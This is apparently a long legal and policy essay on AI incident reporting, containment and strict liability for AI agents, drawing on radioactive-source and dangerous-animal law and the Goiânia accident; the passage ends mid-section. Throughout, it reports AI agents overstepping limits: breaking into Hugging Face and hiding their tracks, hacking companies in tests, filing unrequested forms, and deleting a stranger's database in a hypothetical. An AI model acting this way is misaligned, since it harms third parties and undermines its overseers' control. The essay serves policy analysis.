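The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Under SB 53, losing control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without an injury, but only in narrow circumstances. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition and that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it. By contrast, a hospital that loses a caesium source must report the loss without waiting to see whether anyone falls ill.

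Europe's position is less clear. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. But the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by death, injury, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure or infringement of fundamental rights. Guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

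The White House demand is the broadest and the vaguest. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) were the first to publish it, in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, on the day of Anthropic's report. The task force warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Eastland reported. It called disclosure a national security obligation but named no penalty, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. No federal statute clearly requires these reports, so a company that refused would risk the administration's displeasure rather than a known fine.

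A deadline that starts when the holder discovers a problem also depends on the holder looking for problems. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip in late September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. If SB 53 had applied, Anthropic would probably still have met the 15-day deadline. One of Anthropic's four hacking incidents happened in January, but the company did not find it until August. Its first search covered roughly 141,000 test records and missed the relevant batch. A later search covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

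The NRC deals with this problem by requiring Category 2 holders to check their sources every week, so a theft should not go unnoticed for months. AI laws could likewise require developers to monitor their running agents and search the records at fixed intervals. Without such a requirement, a shorter reporting deadline would mostly burden the companies that monitor most closely.

Even a company that knows about an incident may be slow to tell the victim. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took almost two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

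In October, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that treats more kinds of events as worth reporting. Under the guidance, an agent's significant uninstructed action is a "control incident" if it compromises the limits its operator set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The guidance also covers near misses, which GovAI wants reporting laws to include. The NRC already requires holders of radioactive material to report attempted thefts, since the next attempt may succeed.

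However, Hoefer points out that a report explaining what failed, and when engineers knew, would be as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. GovAI suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early. By mid-November, the White House task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that reported critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such protection is sensible if it covers the act of reporting, but if it covered the harm itself, a careless company could escape the consequences by reporting it promptly.

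### Containing something that can be copied

A weekly inventory works for caesium because if a capsule is in the safe, no thief has it. A thief who copies a model's parameters can leave the original in place, so a developer learns very little by checking that the original is still there and has to watch what leaves its computers instead.

Recapturing an AI model also differs from recapturing an animal. Sheriff's deputies ended the Zanesville escape within about a day by killing most of the animals. OpenAI could begin shutting down its tests in July because the models were running on computers it controlled. It could not do the same to a stolen or published copy on a stranger's machine. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that freely available models could power a worm, a program that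 spreads from one device to the next. Their worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Turning off one company's computers would not end an outbreak of that kind.

Containment also reduces the usefulness of AI more than that of radioactive materials or dangerous animals. A blood irradiator works in a locked room, and visitors can see a tiger through a fence, but an AI agent without internet access can't book a flight or deal with a customer's email. Anthropic could cut off web access for its internal evaluations because it could accept less realistic tests, but doing the same to its customers would remove much of what they pay for.

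Offline testing has its own risk, because a practice copy of the web will never be complete and someone needs to know how an agent behaves on real websites before the public relies on it. The visa applications began after a practice page failed to load.

Containing an agent already in use therefore requires limiting what it may do while connected. A developer might let it read any public page but require a person's approval before it submits a form to a government office, spends money or deletes files. Filling in forms is an ordinary use of an agent, and the Philadelphia tip was a problem because of where the form went. The limits have to depend on the task and its setting, which is the strongest argument for Coglianese and Crum's leash.

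Human supervisors may not be able to contain a powerful AI agent. A person who has to approve hundreds of actions a day will soon approve them without reading, and an agent can do a lot of damage in the 30 minutes that OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. Software would then contain the agent from moment to moment, while people decided how sensitive the alarm should be, who could override it and who could restart the agent afterwards. An auditor could check those decisions before any agent escaped.

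## Holding the owner liable without proof of fault

Under negligence law, a keeper who took reasonable care owes nothing to a person hurt when containment fails. In the nineteenth century, English judges made an exception for dangerous animals, holding their keepers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Several of the AI bills of 2026 would extend this exception to powerful models.

### The rules for animals

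In *May v Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit Sophia May. She and her husband sued its keeper, alleging that he knew it attacked people but not that he had been careless in securing it. His lawyers argued that the claim failed without an allegation of carelessness. The Court of Queen's Bench disagreed and held that he was at fault for keeping the monkey at all once he knew that it bit people, a principle called the known-propensity rule.

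The defendants in *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890) exhibited an elephant without knowing that it was dangerous, and it attacked Mr Filburn. The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway, because elephants are not a harmless kind of animal and anyone who keeps one does so at his own risk. In 1957 a judge applied this wild-animal rule to a trained circus elephant that he thought was no more dangerous than a cow.

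The Animals Act 1971 replaced these cases in England and Wales with similar rules. Under section 2, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. A species is dangerous if people in the British Isles do not commonly domesticate it and its adults are likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. For every other species, the keeper is strictly liable only if three conditions hold:

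- The damage was of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or was likely to be severe if it happened.
- That likelihood came from a characteristic that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

The House of Lords had to interpret the second condition in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something frightened a group of horses in a Devon field one night, and they broke out and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car and seriously injured him. The Henleys, who kept the horses, had fenced the field properly. The judges still held them liable, by three votes to two, because bolting is normal for a horse only when something has frightened it, and the Henleys knew that horses do this. The two dissenting judges did not think Parliament had meant to impose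 strict liability for an ordinary horse behaving normally.

Each American state has its own rules, but courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law by an association of judges, lawyers and professors. Section 22 makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm it causes. A wild animal is one of a kind that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone unless restrained. Section 23 imposes the same liability for other animals if the owner knew, or had reason to know, that the animal had a dangerous tendency abnormal for its kind. Many states make dog owners pay even for a first bite.

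A strictly liable keeper still has some defences. Under the 1971 Act, he owes nothing to people who were wholly to blame for their injuries or voluntarily accepted the risk, and usually nothing to trespassers. Section 24 of the Restatement excludes from strict liability claims anyone who approached the animal to get some benefit from it, such as a groom or a vet. It also protects a keeper who is legally required to keep the animal. Under both systems, a victim's carelessness can reduce the damages.

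Section 24 would treat the users of an AI system differently from strangers. A user who asks an agent to tidy up his files has sought a benefit from it, so if it deleted them, he would have to sue for negligence or under his contract. A stranger whose files it deleted could still claim under strict liability.

### Reservoirs, explosives and the American test

Strict liability spread from animals to other hazards through *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site but did not seal them, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands himself had not been careless, but the judges still made him pay. They held that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes is liable for the damage if it does. One of them, Colin Blackburn, reasoned partly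 from the older rule on straying cattle. The House of Lords agreed but limited the principle to "non-natural" uses of land.

English courts have since narrowed the rule to escapes from land that someone has put to an extraordinary and dangerous use. American courts took it in a broader direction and developed the category of abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, sets out the six factors that the second Restatement, of 1977, told judges to weigh:

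1. How high the risk of some harm is.
2. How great the harm is likely to be.
3. Whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk.
4. How far the activity is a matter of common usage.
5. Whether the place is inappropriate for it.
6. Whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

The third Restatement reduces these to two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Blasting meets both conditions. Driving kills far more people, but almost everyone does it, so an injured pedestrian usually has to prove that the driver was careless.

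### Why care is only half the problem

Strict liability can reduce accidents even when it doesn't make owners more careful. A keeper with a good cage won't build a better one just because he has to pay for accidents that no reasonable cage would prevent. But the number of accidents also depends on how much of an activity people do, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), and a court applying negligence looks mostly at how carefully they do it.

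Suppose someone carries out an activity z times. Each time he spends x on care and causes expected harm of h(x), which falls as he spends more. If the activity brings him a total benefit of u(z), the net gain to society is:

u(z) − z × (x + h(x))

The best level of care, x\*, minimises x + h(x). Both rules lead the owner to spend x\*, provided the courts set the standard of reasonable care correctly. He does so under negligence to avoid liability, and under strict liability to minimise his own total cost.

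But the two rules lead to different amounts of activity. Under negligence, a careful person pays nothing for the harm that remains, so he repeats the activity until doing it once more is worth only x\* to him. Under strict liability, he stops when doing it once more is worth only x\* + h(x\*) to him, which is its full cost to society.

Suppose a tiger keeper makes $20,000 a year after paying for an excellent cage. There is still a one per cent chance each year that the tiger will get out and do $3 million of harm, so the expected harm is $30,000 a year. Under negligence, he is not liable for that harm because he has been careful, so he keeps the tiger and society loses an average of $10,000 a year. Under strict liability, he would bear that loss himself, so he would give the tiger up. If he made $40,000 a year, he would keep the tiger under either rule, and strict liability would only change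 who paid for the injuries.

This matters for AI because a company can increase its activity very quickly. Suppose a well-supervised agent has a one in a million chance each day of causing a $2 million loss to a stranger. The expected harm from one agent is $2 a day. If the company chooses to run a million of them, the expected harm is $2 million a day, and under negligence the company may owe none of it.

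Shavell also pointed out a drawback: under strict liability, victims who expect full compensation have less reason to limit their own activity. Reducing damages for careless victims would still encourage people to back up their data, but it would not discourage them from connecting more of their business to the internet. No ordinary liability rule leads both injurers and victims to choose the right amount of activity. This problem hardly matters for tigers, because people should not have to stay indoors to avoid a neighbour's tiger.

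### The case for applying strict liability to AI

Weil bases his argument on the same gap in negligence law. If he ran someone over in his SUV, a court would ask whether he had been speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat AI the same way. They would check whether a developer had done the usual tests before releasing a model, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all.

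That omission is more serious for AI than for cars, because the usual precautions are immature. If criminals get round a model's safeguards and use it to run a huge internet scam, the developer will probably win in court if its safeguards were standard. Weil thinks the developer would probably win even if its engineers knew the safeguards would not hold. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to delay release until better safeguards existed.

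The most common objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer and its customers will still find it worth paying for the harm. That is true only if the developer collects most of the benefit. Suppose a model is worth $50 million to society and causes $30 million of expected harm, but earns its developer only $20 million. Strict liability would stop its release, even though the model would leave society $20 million better off. The objection is stronger for a model that speeds up medical research than for a tiger park, whose visitors pay for most of what they enjoy.

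Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, bases strict liability for AI on the rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. An AI system has no money and no fear of being sued, so a court can influence its behaviour only through the people who control it. Those people can improve it, insure it and decide how much to use it, while the victim usually can't protect herself. The point about victims is a little too strong, since a database owner can keep backups, but it is true of a pedestrian hit by a driverless car.

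Henson applies the six-factor test to a tool that hospitals use to select patients for extra care, which favoured white patients over Black ones. She concludes that the tool may well be abnormally dangerous. The example is odd because the third factor is whether reasonable care can remove the risk. In 2019, researchers who studied a tool of this kind reported that most of the bias disappeared when it predicted patients' illnesses instead of their medical costs. Predicting costs sounds like a mistake that ordinary care could have prevented.

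Henson's more general point is better. Developers admit they do not fully understand how their models reach their results, and it is hard to decide what precautions were reasonable against a failure nobody could describe in advance. When applying the test to AI, she would therefore drop two factors, common usage and the place where the activity happens. Neither change is trivial, and common usage is one of the two conditions kept in the third Restatement.

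Victims also have trouble getting evidence. The Future of Life Institute argues that they cannot prove carelessness when decisions about design, training and safety are made privately inside a few companies. But Lior herself told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. This kind of inference is less helpful when an AI agent does something no one had thought to forbid.

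### An alternative: judge the AI by a human standard

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a less drastic change. Much of the law depends on what someone intended, and they argue that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. A company might therefore escape liability by having a program do something that would be unlawful if an employee did it on purpose. Ayres and Balkin would close this gap by holding AI to objective standards, which in practice would require the people who design and use it to take reasonable care.

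Their basic principle is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with an AI agent. If a human adviser owes clients the highest standard of care, a company that gives the same advice through a program owes it too. Strict liability would still apply wherever it applies to humans, so a company that used an AI system to set off dynamite would be strictly liable because it used dynamite.

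This fits existing law more easily than treating AI as a wild animal, and a court could apply it without classifying AI at all. If courts judged an agent's actions as they would an employee's, the rule on employers could make a company liable for a reckless agent even if it had supervised the agent properly. Ayres and Balkin mostly write about the care taken by the people behind the program, so it is uncertain how often their approach would have that result.

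A reasonable-care standard does less to control how much a company uses AI than how carefully it uses it. Ayres and Balkin say that regulation should cover the choice to use AI in the first place, but a judge deciding whether a company took reasonable care would find it difficult to say that the company had run 900,000 agents too many.

### Doubts about the comparison

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. If he is right, a legislature would have to enact the strict liability Weil argues for.

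The condition about common usage also weighs against strict liability, because hundreds of millions of people use AI models, many of them every day. Supporters of strict liability can answer that only a few companies train frontier models, so training one is as uncommon as blasting. But the commentary to the third Restatement treats supplying electricity as common, even though few companies do it, because the wires run everywhere. A court could easily treat AI the same way. A legislature can ignore the condition, as the Future of Life Institute's bill would.

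Other critics think the comparisons are badly chosen. Their main complaints are that:

- Tigers and dynamite had already hurt people when courts made their keepers strictly liable, and everyone agreed that they were dangerous. AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether it will.
- Supporters of strict liability pick the features that AI shares with dynamite and ignore the ones it doesn't, without explaining which features matter.
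- Judges have worked out standards of care for chainsaws and surgery with the help of expert witnesses, so they could do it for AI.

The first complaint is weaker than it was, because the break-ins of 2026 showed that agents can harm strangers without anyone telling them to, although the harm was far from catastrophic. The second complaint applies to Weil's dynamite example but less well to his tiger example. Dynamite has no goals of its own, whereas a tiger does things that its keeper didn't want and couldn't have predicted in detail, and the law makes the keeper pay for precisely that reason.

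A sensible response to the third complaint is to keep negligence but make the company prove that it was careful. The company has the records, so it should have to produce them. Airlines already face a version of this rule under the Montreal Convention of 1999. An airline must pay for a passenger's injury up to a fixed limit whether or not it was at fault, and above that limit unless it proves that it was not negligent. Reversing the burden of proof would solve most of the problem of locked-up evidence. It would not reduce the amount of activity, because a company that proved it was careful would still pay nothing for the harm its agents caused, even if it ran a million of them.

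### Is an AI model a tiger or a dog?

Under the 1971 Act, a species can be dangerous because it is likely to do severe damage or because any damage it does is likely to be severe. An elephant rarely hurts anyone, but it qualifies in the second way because it weighs several tonnes. Most AI errors are wrong answers that do little damage, but an agent that can find security flaws and has access to other people's computers fits the second description much better than an ordinary chatbot does.

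If AI models are more like dogs, liability depends on their record, and most models had hardly any until 2026. 葉 puts the number of OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in at about 1,200, and reports that they tried to cover their tracks. OpenAI called the episode "unprecedented", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), but a similar incident would now have a precedent. A new model trained by similar methods is a bit like a puppy whose parents both bit people, and a court might well find that its developer had reason to know what it could do.

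The American and English versions of the known-propensity rule could give opposite results for AI agents. Under section 23 of the Restatement, the dangerous tendency has to be abnormal for the animal's kind. If most frontier agents sometimes break rules to finish a task, that tendency is normal for their kind, and each owner could cite the other agents as a defence. The rule would therefore protect companies most when dangerous tendencies were common across the industry. Under the English Act, a normal characteristic can still support liability if it appears only in particular circumstances. An agent that behaves well until something blocks its task, and then works around the obstacle, resembles the horses in *Mirvahedy*, which were calm until something frightened them.

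The English version therefore suits AI fairly well, but both versions have a serious flaw. Liability depends on what the keeper knew, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results creates evidence against itself, while a competitor that tests less can say it didn't know of the danger. The American phrase "reason to know" reduces the advantage of testing less but doesn't remove it. The wild-animal rule avoids the problem because the keeper is liable regardless of what it knew.

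### The American bills

The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), is the closest to the wild-animal rule. A state that passed it would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Businesses and people who only used the model would not be liable under the Act. Victims could sue within six years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury, and a developer could not force them into arbitration by contract.

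Most of the bill's harm thresholds are very high, but "significant disruption of critical infrastructure" has no minimum cost. If a model shut down a regional water system for two days, its developer could be strictly liable even if the repairs were cheap.

The bill's text also differs from the institute's summary. According to the summary, developing frontier AI is ultra-hazardous only when it causes catastrophic harm. The bill calls the activity abnormally dangerous "within the meaning of the common law", without that limit, and a separate section preserves every other common-law claim. A lawyer for someone with a smaller loss could argue that the legislature had already decided the hardest question in an ordinary strict liability case, which is whether the activity is abnormally dangerous. The developer would reply that the bill's next clause mentions only catastrophic harm. A legislature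 that adopted the bill should specify whether the label also applies to smaller losses.

In Congress, Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, another strict liability proposal, is meant to clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause, according to Wu. It would cover the everyday losses that the model bill leaves out. The draft SAFE AI Act would also cover them. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

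Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that the senators who wanted liability in September also sought criminal penalties. Hawley and Murphy's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would impose them by amending the main federal hacking statute. 葉 reports that federal and state attorneys general could bring cases, and that Murphy warned executives that they might go to prison. It makes sense that a bill with prison as a possible penalty requires proof of knowledge or of missing safeguards, because strict liability is much easier to justify when the only penalty is financial.

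Other proposals would treat AI as a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 bill, would create a federal right to sue when an AI system causes harm. The Drug and Device Law Blog (2025) lists four possible claims under it: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. A broader Senate discussion draft also combines negligence, strict liability and warranty claims, but would override state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) describes the Future of Life Institute's second model bill for states, which responds to courts' uncertainty about whether an AI model is a product.

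Under strict product liability, the victim does not have to prove that the company was careless, but must still prove that the product was defective. For a design defect, that often means showing that a safer design was available. The rule for wild animals requires no proof of a defect, because a tiger that mauls someone is not defective. Applying the same rule to AI would help people harmed by a system whose design nobody yet knows how to improve.

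At least one bill would instead limit developers' liability. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not be liable for critical harms if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms would include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The Future of Life Institute would hold developers liable without proof of fault at almost exactly this level of harm. OpenAI supported the Illinois bill in April, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026).

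The best argument for such a shield is the same as the one for protecting companies that report incidents early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" and describes versions that require outside audits in return. The Illinois bill requires very little, so a merely careless developer could avoid liability for a disaster by publishing two documents, leaving the victims to bear the losses.

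### The European Union

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have kept negligence as the basis for liability but made it easier to prove. A court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

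After the incidents of 2026, some politicians want to try again. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left. One recent concern is harm that an AI system does during testing, before it is sold.

A new Product Liability Directive will cover some of the same ground. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect or the link if it seems likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time,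 unless the country concerned has removed that defence. This could be very useful to frontier AI companies.

The directive protects only individuals. It covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data not used for professional purposes. For example, someone who lost family photographs could claim the cost of recovering them, but a business could not claim for lost customer records.

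### One deleted database under each rule

Suppose a haulage company tells its AI agent to free up space on the company's own servers. Without being told to, the agent finds a working password for a small online shop's database and deletes the contents. The shop spends $500,000 rebuilding its records and meanwhile loses $1.5 million in sales. The shop has no contract with the haulage company or the model's developer.

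| Rule | What the shop has to show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence** | The company omitted a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the deletion | Wins only with proof of carelessness |
| **Known-propensity rule** | The keeper knew, or in the US had reason to know, that the agent was dangerous in this way | Could win on the English wording, harder on the American |
| **Wild-animal rule** | The agent belongs to a dangerous kind and caused the loss | Wins if the rule covers data |
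| **EU product liability** | The agent was defective and destroyed private data | Loses, because it is a business |
| **Future of Life Institute's model bill** | The harm was catastrophic | Loses, because $2 million is far below $1 billion |

Under negligence, the shop's best argument is that the company should have required a person's approval before the agent deleted anything. This would have cost little, and the incidents of 2026 made the danger easy to foresee. According to the website Humanoid Liability, a California law called AB 316 prevents a company from arguing that the AI acted by itself, but still lets it show that it took ordinary care. If the company had required approval and the agent had found a way round it, the shop would probably lose. Even if the shop proved negligence, many American courts would not let a stranger recover purely financial losses, so it might not recover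 the $1.5 million in lost sales.

Under the known-propensity rule, the haulage company might truthfully say that it did not know how such agents behave when they run short of space. The developer would find this harder to say if its own tests had shown its agents using passwords they found. Whether the company or the developer should count as the keeper is a separate problem. Under the American wording, the shop would also have to explain why the tendency was abnormal for an AI agent.

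The wild-animal rule is the most favourable to the shop, because the quality of the company's supervision no longer matters. But section 22 of the Restatement covers only physical harm, which means injury to people or damage to land and tangible property, and American courts have disagreed about whether data is tangible. A legislature that copied the rule word for word could therefore make owners strictly liable for a robot that broke a window but not for an agent that ruined a business. Any AI version of the rule should mention data explicitly.

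The model bill would not help the shop unless its database supported critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network. Victims can combine a year's damage from the same developer's models, so 501 such deletions at $2 million each would exceed $1 billion and make the developer strictly liable for all of them. The haulage company would not be liable under the bill either way, because it only used the model.

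Trahan's draft and the SAFE AI draft come closest to solving the shop's problem, because both focus on harm to third parties and neither requires a catastrophe. Legislators could also keep the strict rule narrow by applying it only to letting an agent act on computers whose owners have not agreed to it. Negligence law would still apply to a chatbot that gave its user a bad recipe. The shop, like the tiger keeper's neighbour, would not have to prove fault, only that the agent had deleted its data.

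## Deciding who the owner is and when responsibility ends

Strict liability helps a victim only if there is an owner to sue. Identifying the owner is easy when a tiger lives in one man's garden. It is harder when he has sold the tiger, lent it to a friend or let it go, and harder still when several companies were involved with an AI agent. The older regimes for radioactive materials and dangerous animals name a responsible party in advance and make it difficult for that party to give up responsibility.

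### Keepers, licensees and plant operators

In England and Wales, section 6(3) of the *Animals Act 1971* makes anyone who owns or possesses an animal its keeper. If a woman boards her horse with a friend, both are keepers. If a child under 16 owns a dog, the head of the household is also a keeper, so a victim can sue an adult.

Someone who loses an animal or gives it up remains its keeper until another person owns or possesses it. A man who turns his python loose on a heath is therefore still liable for what it does. Scottish law expressly applies the same rule to escaped and abandoned animals. But a person who catches a stray to stop it doing damage, or to return it, does not become its keeper just by holding it. Without that exception, the risk of liability would discourage people from catching loose dogs.

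Owning the land where an animal lives is not enough to make someone its keeper either. DWF's *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024) describes a woman whose horse kicked her in the face. She said the landowners had frightened her horses by driving a small tractor through the paddock. DWF, the law firm defending them, had her claim under the Act struck out because they were not the horse's keepers, and she appealed. She had also sued them for negligence, which doesn't depend on who the keeper is.

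Under the NRC's rules, a hospital that no longer wants its caesium must transfer it to someone licensed to hold it or dispose of it lawfully. Letting its own licence expire doesn't end the hospital's responsibility, because the licence continues to cover the material until the NRC ends the licence in writing. Until then, the hospital must keep controlling access to the source.

Nuclear power has the strictest rule, known as channelling. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the plant's operator alone is liable for an accident, even if others contributed to it. If a badly made pipe causes a leak, the victims can claim only from the operator, not from the pipe's manufacturer. The operator can generally recover the money from the manufacturer only if their contract allows it.

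Channelling liability to the operator gives victims a defendant they can identify at once. It also reduces the liability of careless manufacturers, so India passed a law in 2010 that let operators recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed out of India, and parliament replaced the law in December 2025.

Under the conventions, liability for nuclear material travelling between two plants passes at the time fixed in a written contract or, if the contract fixes none, when the receiving operator takes charge of the material, so some operator is liable throughout the journey. But the conventions do not cover finished radioactive sources for hospitals and factories, such as the one that caused the Goiânia accident.

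### The abandoned source in Goiânia

The Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia was a private clinic owned by a partnership of doctors. According to the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), Brazil's nuclear regulator, CNEN, approved the import of the clinic's caesium source in 1971. The licence made a physicist and one of the doctors jointly responsible for meeting its conditions. They had to tell CNEN about any significant change to the equipment or premises.

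Around the end of 1985, the clinic took its cobalt machine to a new building, left the caesium machine in the old one and did not tell CNEN. Ownership of what remained there was in dispute. According to Justiça Federal's *Sentença nº 720/92* (1992), the judgment in the criminal case, prosecutors said the site had passed to a charity hospital after a court decision, and then to the state's pension institute. They also accused a former partner of having the doors, windows and roof tiles removed, which let anyone walk in. Most of the clinic was soon rubble, but the treatment rooms still stood, and vagrants apparently used them.

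In September 1987, two scrap collectors, Roberto Alves and Wagner Pereira, heard that the ruin contained valuable equipment. They used simple tools to remove the part of the machine that held the source, and took it to Alves's house in a wheelbarrow. Both men were soon vomiting. Pereira saw a doctor, who diagnosed an allergic reaction to bad food.

Alves worked on the part under a mango tree and pierced the capsule with a screwdriver. He thought the powder inside might be gunpowder and tried to light it. On 18 September he sold the pieces to a scrap dealer, Devair Ferreira, who noticed the powder glowing blue that night. Ferreira thought it might be precious or even supernatural, and over the next few days friends and relatives came to see it. Some took home fragments the size of rice grains, and some rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. Ferreira's brother put some on the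 table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter, Leide, handled it while she ate.

Ferreira's wife, Maria Gabriela, became convinced that the powder was making everyone ill. On 28 September she and an employee took a bag containing the remains of the source by bus to the city's health department, where she told a doctor that it was killing her family. He left the bag on his desk for some time and then moved it to a chair in the courtyard.

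The next morning, a visiting physicist borrowed a radiation meter from a uranium-prospecting office. The needle went to the top of the scale while he was still some distance from the source, so he assumed the meter was broken and went back for another. He arrived just in time to persuade the fire brigade not to throw the source into a river.

An amount of caesium salt smaller than a golf ball killed four people: Maria Gabriela, Leide and two of the scrap dealer's employees, aged 18 and 22, who had been dismantling the part for its lead. Devair Ferreira received a higher estimated dose than any of them, 7 gray, but survived, possibly because he spent more time out of the house. The authorities checked about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. They evacuated 200 people from 41 houses, demolished seven homes and filled more than 275 lorries with radioactive waste.

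The IAEA placed responsibility for the source's security on the people named in the licence, whatever the regulator had or hadn't done. The authorities acted quickly, and by 12 October they had charged the clinic's three owners with causing grave injury (Los Angeles Times, *The World*, 1987). In November federal prosecutors also charged the physicist and the former partner. The indictment by the Ministério Público Federal (1987) alleged that the doctors and the physicist knew the rules for taking such a machine out of use and had told CNEN nothing. The doctors denied causing the deaths, and their lawyers questioned whether anyone could have moved the part in a wheelbarrow. The courts eventually convicted several people connected with the clinic of negligent homicide but let them do community service instead of going to prison.

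Two of the victims, the scrap collectors who found the machine, also sued the government. The federal government argued that the machine had belonged to the state's pension institute when they found it. According to STJ's *Césio 137* (2017), Brazil's Superior Court of Justice rejected this defence and held the federal and state governments jointly liable for failing to inspect. A lower court had found that the accident would not have happened if CNEN's staff had told the state health department what should happen to the machine after the clinic closed.

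A rule based only on possession would have made Alves and Pereira the keepers of the Goiânia source when they took it, even though they did not know what it was. The licence avoided this by naming a doctor and a physicist who would remain responsible even if they lost the source. But naming them did not prevent the accident, because nobody checked whether they were still looking after the source.

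As a cheap remedy, the IAEA suggested making licence holders send the regulator a postcard each time they checked a strong source. If the postcards stopped, the regulator would know to visit. Similarly, an AI agent could ask a named person at fixed intervals to confirm that someone was still supervising it, and shut down if nobody replied.

### Lost sources and escaped animals

The Goiânia capsule was an orphan source, a radioactive source that nobody controls because it was lost, abandoned or stolen. There have been many since. In Thailand in 2000, a company kept disused radiotherapy machines in a car park without permission. Scrap collectors opened one, and three people died. In 2010 a university in Delhi auctioned an old irradiator as scrap, and a scrapyard worker died. In 2023 a mining company's caesium capsule, smaller than a coin, fell off a lorry somewhere along a 1,400-kilometre route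 in Western Australia. Searchers took about a week to find it.

Governments voluntarily tell the IAEA about cases of radioactive material outside proper control. They reported 147 for 2024, about the usual number, and have reported more than 4,000 since 1993. Few involve smugglers. Sources often turn up in scrap metal. If a furnace melts one before anyone notices, that destroys its serial number and makes its owner very hard to trace. In 2025 American inspectors found caesium in frozen shrimp from Indonesia, and investigators there traced the contamination to a plant that melted scrap.

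When Terry Thompson's animals got loose near Zanesville, Ohio, in 2011, everyone knew who owned them, but Thompson was dead, so nobody could ask him how many there were or make him help catch them. Six animals survived and went to the Columbus Zoo, which looked after them without becoming their owner. One died there, and in 2012 Thompson's widow took the other five back to the farm. The animals did get a new owner, but only after sheriff's deputies had dealt with the danger.

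An AI agent could outlast its owner too. If a company fails but its cloud account still has money in it, the company's agents may keep running.

### The companies behind an AI agent

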